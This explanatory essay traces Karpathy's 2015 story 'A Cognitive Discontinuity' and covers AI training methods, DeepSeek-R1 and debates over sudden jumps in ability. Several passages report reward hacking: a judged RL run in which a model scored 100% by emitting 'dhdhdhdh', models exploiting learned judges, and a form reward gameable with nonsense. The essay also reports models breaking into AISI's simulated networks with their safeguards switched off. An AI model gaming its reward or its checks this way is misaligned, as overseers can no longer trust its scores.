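# Andrej Karpathy's 2015 short story "A Cognitive Discontinuity"

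## Karpathy and the state of AI in November 2015

"Short Story on AI: A Cognitive Discontinuity" is a science-fiction story that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published on his personal blog on 14 November 2015, when he was finishing a doctorate at Stanford University. In the story, people who train AI agents at large scale meet a system far more capable than they expected. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment to carry out a task. The "discontinuity" of the title is a jump in ability much larger than the earlier trend would suggest. The story draws on the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do.

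Karpathy calls the piece the "first part of a short story collection" in the index of his blog, but he introduces it more modestly in the post itself as a "first ever half-serious attempt at a story". The blog's only other story, "Forward Pass", appeared in March 2021. Searches turn up little published commentary on the 2015 story, although writers have returned to other posts on the blog years later.

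Karpathy was a working researcher when he wrote the story. According to his website, he first encountered deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) in Geoffrey Hinton's classes at the University of Toronto. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned during training until the program produces the right outputs. He then took a master's degree at the University of British Columbia, where he wrote controllers for simulated bodies. At Stanford, under the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, he worked on networks that recognise images and others that describe them in words. He also designed the university's first deep learning course, which grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017.

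Karpathy worked on a different approach to machine learning in each of his three internships. At Google in 2011, he worked on learning from unlabeled videos. He returned in 2013 for a project that relied heavily on labels, with a dataset of 1.1 million YouTube videos sorted into 487 kinds of sport. *Feature Learning Escapades* (Karpathy, 2014) informally describes how the first project led to the second. In the summer of 2015, a few months before the story, he joined the deep reinforcement learning team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where he worked with Koray Kavukcuoglu and Volodymyr Mnih.

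OpenAI launched in December 2015, within a month of the story, with Karpathy among its founding members. He left in 2017, directed AI at Tesla until 2022, and worked at OpenAI again from 2023 to 2024. He then turned to teaching and founded the education company Eureka Labs. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict human text.

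### Three ways to train an agent

The story is about training agents, and the main training methods are easy to confuse. Web-based agents, which Karpathy studied in a 2017 paper, can illustrate the differences. Suppose an agent has to fill in an online form by clicking in the right boxes, typing a name and a date of birth, and pressing the submit button.

Supervised learning means training a model to reproduce correct answers given in labelled examples. For the form, the data might be thousands of screenshots, each with a label marking where the surname box is. The network makes a guess, and the training program compares it with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. Batra's Georgia Tech lecture slides, *CS 7643*, describe this as learning from a "teacher". Labels are expensive because somebody has to produce them. Each one also answers only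 one question about one screen, so a network trained to find the surname box every time still cannot fill in a form.

Imitation learning is supervised learning on recorded human actions. Here the data are recordings of people filling in forms, with every screen paired with the click or keystroke the person made next. The correction works as before, except that the "right answer" is now whatever the person did. People in the recordings rarely open the wrong menu, so an agent that opens one reaches a screen unlike those it trained on and is more likely to make another mistake. Even without that effect, an agent that picks the right action 99% of the time gets through fifty actions without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Copying also doesn't directly train the agent to do better than the people it copies.

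Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. It needs an environment where the agent can try things and a rule for giving reward, such as one point when the site accepts a correctly completed form and nothing otherwise, but it doesn't need recordings. The agent isn't told which of its actions were right. If it types the name correctly but puts the date in the wrong box, it gets the same zero as if it had done nothing. A beginner may never score. If a form takes ten correct actions in a row and the agent picks each at random from twenty possibilities, it will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts, and until it succeeds it has nothing to learn from. The reward rule also has to be chosen carefully, because if the point comes whenever the site accepts the form, an agent can earn it by typing nonsense in the right format.

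The two methods are mathematically closer than this suggests. Karpathy compared them in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a long tutorial he published on his blog in May 2016. Let x be what the agent sees, y an action, and p(y | x) the probability that the network gives to that action. Supervised learning adjusts the network to raise the sum of log p(y | x) over all the examples, where each y is a correct answer from the data. Policy gradients, the kind of RL he was explaining, raises the sum of A · log p(y | x), where y is an action the agent itself took and A is a number computed from how things turned out afterwards, positive if they went better than usual and negative if worse. The agent's own actions therefore serve as the labels, and the sign of A determines whether training makes each one more or less likely. The difficulty lies in A, which is known only later and scores good and bad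 moves together.

### What neural networks could do in 2015

Images came first. Researchers measured progress mostly on ImageNet, a contest in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its "top-5 error" is the share of photographs whose true category is missing from the program's five best guesses. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) gives the best error for each year: 25.77% in 2011, 15.31% in 2012, 11.20% in 2013, 6.66% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. Every year, then, removed between about a quarter and a half of the errors that remained. (The last figure became public in December 2015, a few weeks after the story.)

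Karpathy had labeled photographs from this contest himself, as he described in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), and he says colleagues now and then call him the "reference human" for it. A "ConvNet", or convolutional network, is the kind of neural network that had come to dominate image recognition. In March 2015, Karpathy wrote in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* that such systems "now work extremely well" on many visual tasks, especially those that amount to simple classification. The same post discussed researchers' finding that they could make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly by altering the image in ways no person would notice. Karpathy showed that much simpler programs could be fooled in the same way, so the flaw was not peculiar to deep networks.

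By autumn 2015, deep neural networks were ordinary enough to play with. Three weeks before the story, Karpathy published *What a Deep Neural Network thinks about your #selfie*, in which he trained a network with 140 million parameters on two million selfies to tell good ones from bad.

Language was further behind. In May 2015 Karpathy published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, which showed networks learning to write one character at a time. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates after every character. From the state it computes a probability for each character that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the character that does come next. To generate text, one draws a character according to the probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats.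 This is supervised learning, but nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies the right answer at every position. Today's language models learn the same basic task in pretraining, predicting the next piece of text.

The amounts of text were tiny by later standards. Karpathy's data page for the project, *char-rnn*, lists all of Shakespeare at 4.6 megabytes, *War and Peace* at 3.3, and the source code of the Linux operating system at 474. The network produced imitations of Shakespeare, computer code and algebraic geometry. *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (Thomas, 2025) reprints a speech that the network wrote for King Lear, which begins "O, if you were a feeble sight, the courtesy of your law". The speech is laid out like a play and sounds a little like one, but it means nothing. Still, the network had started from single letters,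 without a dictionary or grammar, and Karpathy asked readers, "how is that even possible?"

He had a partial answer within weeks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), he, Justin Johnson and Fei-Fei Li looked inside such networks and found individual cells that tracked the length of a line, or whether a quotation or bracket was still open. Recurrent networks were already used for translation, speech recognition and image captioning, but the three wrote that the reasons for the networks' performance and failures "remain poorly understood".

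The post went viral because, as Thomas recalls, the field still felt like an "AI winter", a period of stalled progress and thin funding, to programmers outside the laboratories, and the post showed them that it was moving fast. Some readers drew a much stronger conclusion. In June 2015, someone shared it on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI, as *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, with the comment that strong AI "may be near". The post's imitation Shakespeare was weak evidence for that. It showed that a network could learn structure such as spelling and layout from raw characters without anyone programming it in, but that is still far from doing a person's work.

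The third line of work, games, was the closest to agents. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, whom Karpathy joined for his internship, and their colleagues trained a network to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. It beat human players at three of the seven games tested and did badly where reward came rarely, as it does with web forms. In his own tutorial Karpathy used Pong, a simple table-tennis game. A 130-line program running on a laptop learned to beat the game's built-in opponent after about 8,000 episodes, or some 200,000 rallies. He called the method "brute force". The network had to learn which movements worked from the score alone, whereas a person starting Pong already understands what a ball and a paddle are and roughly how a ball will bounce.

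Karpathy wrote "RL is hot!" at the start of that tutorial in May 2016, and one reason he listed was that computers were beating champions at the board game Go. But when the story came out in November 2015, DeepMind had not yet announced its Go program, so a reader would have known about the Atari results and perhaps some simulated animals learning to run.

Each of these systems did only one kind of thing. The Pong player, for example, could not caption a photograph. Karpathy described the period similarly to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, recalling it as a time of separate networks for separate tasks. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays by scientists, was impressed by how well deep learning improved with scale and expected it to solve harder problems soon. But the contributor considered supervised deep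 networks "still far from achieving general intelligence", arguing that they resemble only the brain's cortex, which needs many other regions to solve more complex problems.

### What Karpathy had expected

Karpathy had put his own expectations on record twice before the story, and both times they were low.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories such as birds, cats and dogs, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. When Karpathy wrote *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), the best program got about 80% of the test pictures right. He wrote a small tool for classifying pictures by hand, labelled 400 of them, and scored about 94%. The pictures varied so much (birds of every type, at every size and angle, sometimes only the head) that he concluded the training set was too small to cover the variety in the test set. He thought it would be hard to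 beat 80%, though "about 85-90%" might be possible if he was wrong about the data. In 2015 he added a note saying that the best result was now 95% and that his prediction had been "way off".

His forecast was further off than it looks, because going from 80% to 95% accuracy removes three quarters of the errors. Even the top of his range left twice as many errors as programs were making four years later, by which time they had also passed his own score. His diagnosis was wrong too. The benchmark still had the same 50,000 training pictures, but better methods learned more from them than he had thought possible.

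The second case is an argument, and it holds up better. Karpathy's 2012 post *The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really, really far away* starts from a photograph of a man weighing himself in a locker room while Barack Obama, behind him, presses a foot on the scale. Karpathy pointed out that to see why people in the background are laughing, you have to recognise a scale from a few white pixels and know that pressing on it raises the reading. You also have to infer that the man cannot see the foot, that people are touchy about their weight, and that the onlookers expect him to be confused and find this funny. Computer vision systems at the time chose one label for a whole picture, and he called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task.

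Karpathy had heard the view that more data and a clever learning algorithm would be enough, and he did not believe it. He asked where one would even find the data to teach a machine how a scale works. He suspected that a computer would need a body, or at least years of continuous experience and the ability to act on the world, plus a learning method that he could "barely even imagine". Three years later he was writing fiction about the large-scale training of agents, which are systems that act in an environment.

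The progress on ImageNet in between did not refute him. The error rate had fallen enormously, but assigning one label per picture was the kind of test he had complained about, and a model could score perfectly on it without being able to explain the joke in the photograph. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, returned to the photograph twelve years after Karpathy wrote about it to look at how far the field had come.

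The captioning work comes nearer to his complaint, since a caption has to describe what is going on. Karpathy opened the May 2015 post with his first attempt at captioning. Recurrent networks were widely thought to be hard to train, but he picked the settings more or less arbitrarily and within a few dozen minutes had descriptions of images "on the edge of making sense". He wrote that the quality of such a simple model's output sometimes "blows past your expectations". One researcher's surprise at image captions is weak evidence about how fast a field is moving, but six months later he gave the people in his story the same experience on a much larger scale.

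## How real agents came to be trained

The people in the story train agents at large scale, and soon after writing it Karpathy tried to build an agent at OpenAI that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Much of the field was then training agents on games. Karpathy told Patel in their October 2025 interview that he had always been "a bit suspicious" of games as a path to AGI. He wanted something more like an accountant that does knowledge work in the real digital world.

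### World of Bits

In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues built a platform on which agents carry out tasks on the internet through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. They needed many varied tasks, each with a clear rule for reward and a website that stayed the same between attempts. So they had crowdworkers write questions in ordinary language and record themselves finding the answers on real websites. They also saved the traffic between browser and site, which gave agents an offline copy to practise on. Agents could then learn by imitating the recordings and by reinforcement learning, using the reward rules.

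Agents trained with the two methods completed a range of the tasks, but the paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explained why agents struggled with jobs like booking a flight or replying to an email. One mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions, so an agent may never earn a reward to learn from. A common remedy was to "warm-start" the agent by giving it some training before trial and error begins.

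OpenAI later returned to the idea with ChatGPT agent. According to The Decoder, Casey Chu, one of its developers, traced the project back to about 2017 and said its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". As of late 2026, agents work with browsers, files and programming tools, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Karpathy now thinks his 2017 project came "way too early". When rewards are so rare, one can "burn a forest" in computing power and make no progress. He told Patel that the agent lacked a good internal representation of the world, such as knowing that a box marked "Surname" is for a name. People now train computer-using agents on top of a language model that has already learned such things from text. He also calls the Atari work a "misstep" that the early OpenAI shared.

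In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a point-by-point commentary on the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that pursuing agents too early was a real and important mistake. He adds that once the groundwork exists, new abilities tend to follow quickly and with little extra work. He also thinks focused effort can make some progress before then, even if it eventually stalls, and gives Atari and OpenAI's Universe (the larger project that included Karpathy's web agents) as examples. World of Bits fits that description fairly well.

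### The route that worked

The successful route is a warm start on an enormous scale, and it uses supervised learning, imitation learning and RL, in that order.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Karpathy's recurrent networks had the same task in 2015, but with far less text. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained the base model behind its R1 system on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four characters to a token, that is roughly a hundred thousand times as much text as the Linux source code that Karpathy used. The scale fits the story's premise, but pretraining does not yet produce an agent. A base model only continues whatever text it receives, and Karpathy calls it "autocomplete". He thinks the network picks up knowledge during pretraining and, separately, develops general ways of spotting and continuing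 patterns, which he considers more valuable.

The model is next trained to imitate chosen examples. Karpathy told Patel that InstructGPT, OpenAI's paper on turning a base model into an assistant, "blew my mind." A little more training on text formatted as conversations made the model conversational, and it kept what it had learned in pretraining. The people who write and select these examples show the model directly how to behave.

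The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but they no longer have to show the model how to solve them.

### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the last stage, reinforcement learning, would work without the middle one. They applied it directly to the base model and called the result R1-Zero.

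For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a set of fixed rules scored them. An answer earned an accuracy reward if its final result was correct. For mathematics this meant matching the known answer, and for programming it meant passing a set of tests. A format reward of equal weight went to answers that marked off the reasoning from the result. Nothing in the scoring depended on how the model had reasoned. The training program then compared each answer with the other 15:

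A = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

This A plays the same role as the A in Karpathy's policy-gradient formula. If all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, each correct answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Two other terms in the method keep the model from changing too much at once.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This problem held back the early web agents, because an agent filling in a web form at random would need trillions of attempts to succeed. But R1-Zero could already solve some problems when RL began. It got 15.6% right on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition whose answers are numbers. At that rate, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one success about 93% of the time, though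 the true figure is lower because some problems are much harder than others.

Over 10,400 training steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. When the team took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer. Late in training the team doubled the maximum length and the score jumped, so part of the gain came from letting the model write longer answers. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

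R1-Zero may have learned this behaviour from its pretraining text, although nobody trained it on worked examples afterwards. That text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say the base model could already generate plausible solutions, and that RL picks out and strengthens the good ones.

R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the team therefore alternated imitation and RL. They began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran RL on reasoning tasks. Next they had the model write many answers, kept the best, and trained it on those together with material on other subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, puts that collection at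 about 800,000 examples. A final round of RL covered all kinds of request. The scores after each stage, in per cent, were:

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Quality of general answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1: imitation of a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1: RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
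| R1: imitation of the larger collection | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1: RL on all kinds of request | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 ended up barely better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics. The extra stages mostly made it better at doing what people asked.

### A bet on supervised learning alone

Someone who bet in 2015 that scaled-up supervised learning would be enough to produce capable agents, without RL, would have been right about the largest part of the training. Pretraining is supervised learning in which the text supplies the labels, and without it RL would have had almost nothing to reward. Imitation also helped a lot. Training on a few thousand examples was enough to reach 59.0% on the AIME, nearly four times the base model's score.

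The bet fails because it doesn't account for where better examples come from. Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do only about as well as the people it copies, and that written solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that a learner needs. R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without copying such solutions during RL. Smaller models later became strong reasoners through imitation alone, but they were imitating R1. A person or an earlier round of RL has to find good solutions before another model can copy them.

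RL, too, is limited, since it needs some way to tell a good result from a bad one. DeepSeek's team avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges. For general requests, which no fixed rule could judge, they used learned judges only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. Karpathy said in April 2026 that software tests suit RL because they pass or fail, while the quality of writing is much harder to judge (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that domains like software are also worth more to business customers, so AI companies put more people on them.

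R1 was still a long way from the agents of 2026. It couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to test. The team expected tool use to be fairly easy to add, since it is not hard to build an environment for practising it.

### "Ghosts" and "terrible" RL

Karpathy calls the products of this process "ghosts". He told Patel that evolution built a great deal into animals. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, and it can't have learned that from rewards in its own lifetime. Language models start by imitating what people have put on the internet, which makes them "a different kind of intelligence". He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody knows how to run. "Ghosts" describes the models' starting point, and he thinks later training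 could and should make them somewhat more like animals.

He is blunter about RL, which he calls "terrible", though he adds that everything before it was much worse. He complains that the model learns little from each attempt, which he calls "sucking supervision through a straw". The model may work on a problem for a minute and take several wrong turns before reaching the right answer. Training then makes every step more likely, including the wrong turns, based on one number at the end.

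If both of R1-Zero's rewards were simple yes-or-no verdicts, its 5.3 million training answers produced at most about 1.3 megabytes of feedback, less than a third of the size of the Shakespeare file Karpathy used in 2015. Yet its AIME score rose fivefold, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining. The result also makes "terrible" seem a little harsh as a description of reinforcement learning, at least for problems with known answers.

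The obvious improvement is to score each step as well as the result. Karpathy objects that another language model usually does the scoring, and RL will find outputs that exploit its mistakes. He described a training run in which the reward suddenly became almost perfect, as if the model had solved mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judging model scored at 100%. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but there will always be other strings that it wrongly scores highly.

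Mowshowitz sums up Karpathy's verdict with "RL is like democracy", a bad system that beats the alternatives people have tried. He agrees that patching a judge one failure at a time won't work, but thinks getting models to review their own work, more as people do, looks "super doable", though he offers no method. Karpathy believes that humans use RL mainly for motor skills, such as throwing, and hardly at all for solving problems. Mowshowitz thinks they use it for intellectual tasks too, because assuming so helps him predict other people's behaviour and his own. Neither has much evidence. The zebra example shows that some abilities are inborn, but it is little evidence of how adults learn algebra.

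### From autocomplete to delegation

When the interview came out, Karpathy had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small version of ChatGPT from start to finish. He had written most of it himself with the help of autocomplete. In a tweet that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that coding agents had been "net unhelpful". They did well on routine code and helped him with Rust, a programming language he was new to. But he had written his own code for synchronizing eight processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard version. One would expect this sort of mistake from a "ghost" trained on many ordinary programs. Mowshowitz had noticed the same tendency in language models, though he suspected that Karpathy's standards were unusually high and his problems unusually hard for them.

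Within about two months, Karpathy had changed how he worked with the agents whose code he had called "slop". In a March 2026 episode of the podcast *No Priors*, transcribed by Versolexis, he said that "something flipped" in December. Until then he had written roughly 80% of his code himself and left the rest to agents. Afterwards he delegated most of it, and by March he thought the agents' share was more than 80%. He didn't claim to have measured any of this.

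By then he had also built autoresearch, in which an agent runs AI experiments in a loop. Automated searches for better model designs are much older, but they tend to choose each change by random variation or imitating evolution (Fortune, 2026). An agent can instead read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. Karpathy called one of the older methods "totally useless by comparison". In October he had told Patel that models were poor at writing code nobody had written before, which was one reason he doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research.

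## Whether abilities appear suddenly, in fiction and in fact

Karpathy's account of his sudden switch to coding agents in December 2025 is one user's report of a jump on one kind of task. The people in his story encounter a jump in general ability, which would show up on many unrelated tasks at once. Even steady progress can seem like a jump to developers who weren't measuring it or were measuring the wrong thing. Evidence for one of these three kinds of discontinuity is often poor evidence for the others.

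### Jumps on a single task

Researchers first argued about whether abilities appear suddenly by comparing language models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models up to a certain size did no better than guessing, and larger ones did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this improvement.

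Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a sum earns a point only when every digit is right, a model that gets most of the digits right scores zero, just like one that guesses. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement with model size looked smooth. They also made the abilities of image networks appear to jump by choosing a strict enough measure. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual gains, so the two groups disagreed mostly about how many of the jumps such scoring explains.

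Small error rates compound over a long task, as they do for an agent trained by imitation. If a model gets each of n independent steps right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole, its chance of success is pⁿ. For 50 steps:

| Reliability per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95.1% |

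Someone watching single steps sees reliability creep up from 90% to 99.9%. Someone watching finished tasks sees a useless model become a dependable one.

The sudden rise is less of an illusion than the table suggests, though. Under the formula, a model that goes from finishing 10% of long tasks to finishing 90% has to make mistakes more than twenty times less often, whether the task has 50 steps or 500. A longer task only delays the rise. So if one model finishes 10% of its tasks and the next finishes 90%, either the second makes far fewer mistakes or the formula doesn't fit the task.

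Agents can often recover from mistakes, so one error doesn't always ruin a task. An agent that gets one step in ten wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes is in effect 99% reliable at each step. Its chance of finishing 50 steps is 60.5%, compared with 0.5% without the fixes, although its first attempts are no better. R1-Zero learned to check its own steps during training, so a single new behavior could plausibly produce a large jump in the number of tasks finished. The jump would also be real to anyone who needs the work done, since a website may reject a form with 49 of its 50 boxes filled in correctly.

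### Breaking into networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average number of steps was therefore 38% higher, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30%.

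AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that there were 11 such runs, and that GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its own. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a well-defended company would fare, but the gap between the models is still striking.

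Compounding probably doesn't explain that gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges graded by difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the hardest grade. By the formula above, even the largest of those gains means that GPT-6 Astra makes about a quarter as many mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished Zero Energy, but if GPT-6 Astra finishes it 90% of the time, a model making four times as many mistakes should finish it more than 60% of the time.

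This is a crude comparison between different tests, but it suggests that Zero Energy contained at least one obstacle the older model couldn't get past at all. That is consistent with AISI's account of the successful runs, in which the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The testers were surprised too. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute had been underestimating progress for a while. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, revised that to every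 4.7 months in February 2026, and then saw newer models beat the projections. Doubling every 8 months means almost threefold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means almost sixfold. Even at the 4.7-month rate, the length would have doubled while AISI was building Zero Energy.

### Choosing experiments

Zero Energy has a single threshold, so it can't show how far below that threshold the older model was. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a continuous scale and measured a skill closer to general ability, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. On each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them on one processor for up to 40 hours of computing. The baseline was the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a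 score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

Among the leading models released since 2023, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months (growth of about 1.8 times a year) until December 2025 and about every 3 months (16 times a year) after that. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3. The statistical test put the break at 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. Karpathy says coding agents began to work that same month. But the data show a bend, and the models released afterwards lie close to the new, steeper line.

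Whether there is a bend depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores, ignoring how much computing each had used, and found no significant break. Those scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't quite cover this, because neither measure is all-or-nothing. The two measures probably differ because scores rise slowly late in a run. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of the final score in 20 hours and takes another 20 to reach 100%. A model that is only about 5% better throughout will reach the expert's final score in 20 hours, and so count as twice as efficient. A laboratory short of computing power would care about the saved hours, but one that only wants the best result would barely notice the difference.

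The finding comes from only eight tasks, all with quick and clear feedback, and the recent doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to real research, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half. They also used a model to check 540 of the submissions for originality. It found no component new to the literature, though it found none in the human experts' submissions either. The models had become much more efficient at tuning and combining known methods.

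### Karpathy's slower forecast

Karpathy's own forecast does not include a sudden arrival. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, which would mean around 2035, twenty years after the story. People in the industry were calling 2025 "the year of agents", but he preferred "the decade of agents". He thought of an agent as an employee or intern one might hire. In his view, the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough for that, couldn't use a computer properly, and didn't remember what people taught them. He gave no calculation for the ten years. After some 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out, he thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

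He also expects AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that economies have had for two and a half centuries. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Karpathy sees AI as continuous with the rest of computing, in which code editors and search engines already helped people build better tools. If so, AGI could be an enormous change without altering the growth rate, because it would replace older sources of growth as they ran out.

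Mowshowitz objects to both halves of the forecast. He says a decade "seems like an eternity" for useful agents, though he finds it less unreasonable for full AGI. Karpathy expects about as much progress in the coming decade as in the last one, and thinks that data, hardware, model designs and training methods all have to improve together. Mowshowitz replies that AI is already speeding up AI research, and that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, someone limited to GPT-3's 2020 design could still train it with today's methods and budgets.

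Mowshowitz points out that Karpathy defines AGI as a system able to do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. It is hard to see how such a system could add so little to growth. Part of Karpathy's answer is that pure knowledge work is only 10% to 20% of the economy, but Mowshowitz cites a McKinsey estimate that knowledge workers were 31% of American workers in 2010. Even Karpathy's upper figure is hard to reconcile with 2% growth. Doubling the output of a fifth of the economy would add 20% to the total, about as much as nine years of ordinary growth. If that took a decade, growth would nearly double during that time, unless shortages elsewhere held it back.

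Agents have improved faster than the interview suggested, as Karpathy's change of habits shows. The questions about AGI and growth are still open. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a published forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that progress on their small tasks carries over to research at the largest scale, and that the trend since December 2025 will last.

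Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, find a fairly smooth trend in the inputs to AI. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times, mostly through many small improvements. Together, these multiply to roughly tenfold a year. How much ability each tenfold increase adds is much less certain, and AI that improves AI could speed up progress. They suggest that the future may be better pictured as a series of transformative changes than as one big step when AGI arrives. This would be much less smooth than Karpathy's 2%, though less abrupt than the change in his story.

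The story and the forecast don't strictly contradict each other. A system can improve suddenly in a laboratory years before companies reorganise their work around it, and only the reorganising would affect national output. Karpathy also told Patel that he had lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in AI and expected more, because they come with "almost surprising regularity". So he expects jumps in how people build AI, but thinks they average out to a steady pace.

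### Two later stories

Two later stories describe a sudden change inside the machine. In Karpathy's 2021 story "Forward Pass", a language model narrates its own awakening, which happened "around the 32nd layer of the 400th token". In a forward pass, the input goes through the network's layers once, and the model then predicts the next token. So the narrator becomes conscious while working out a single word, a few hundred words into a text.

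This awakening is temporary activity set off by the text the model is reading. It doesn't come from training, because a model's parameters don't change while it reads, and the same text would set it off again in the same way. The narrator notices at once and feels "a jolt", but people outside see only the words it produces. Karpathy got the idea from a blog post in which Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 a Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. A model could become conscious without its answers changing, so even a perfect set of ability tests could miss it.

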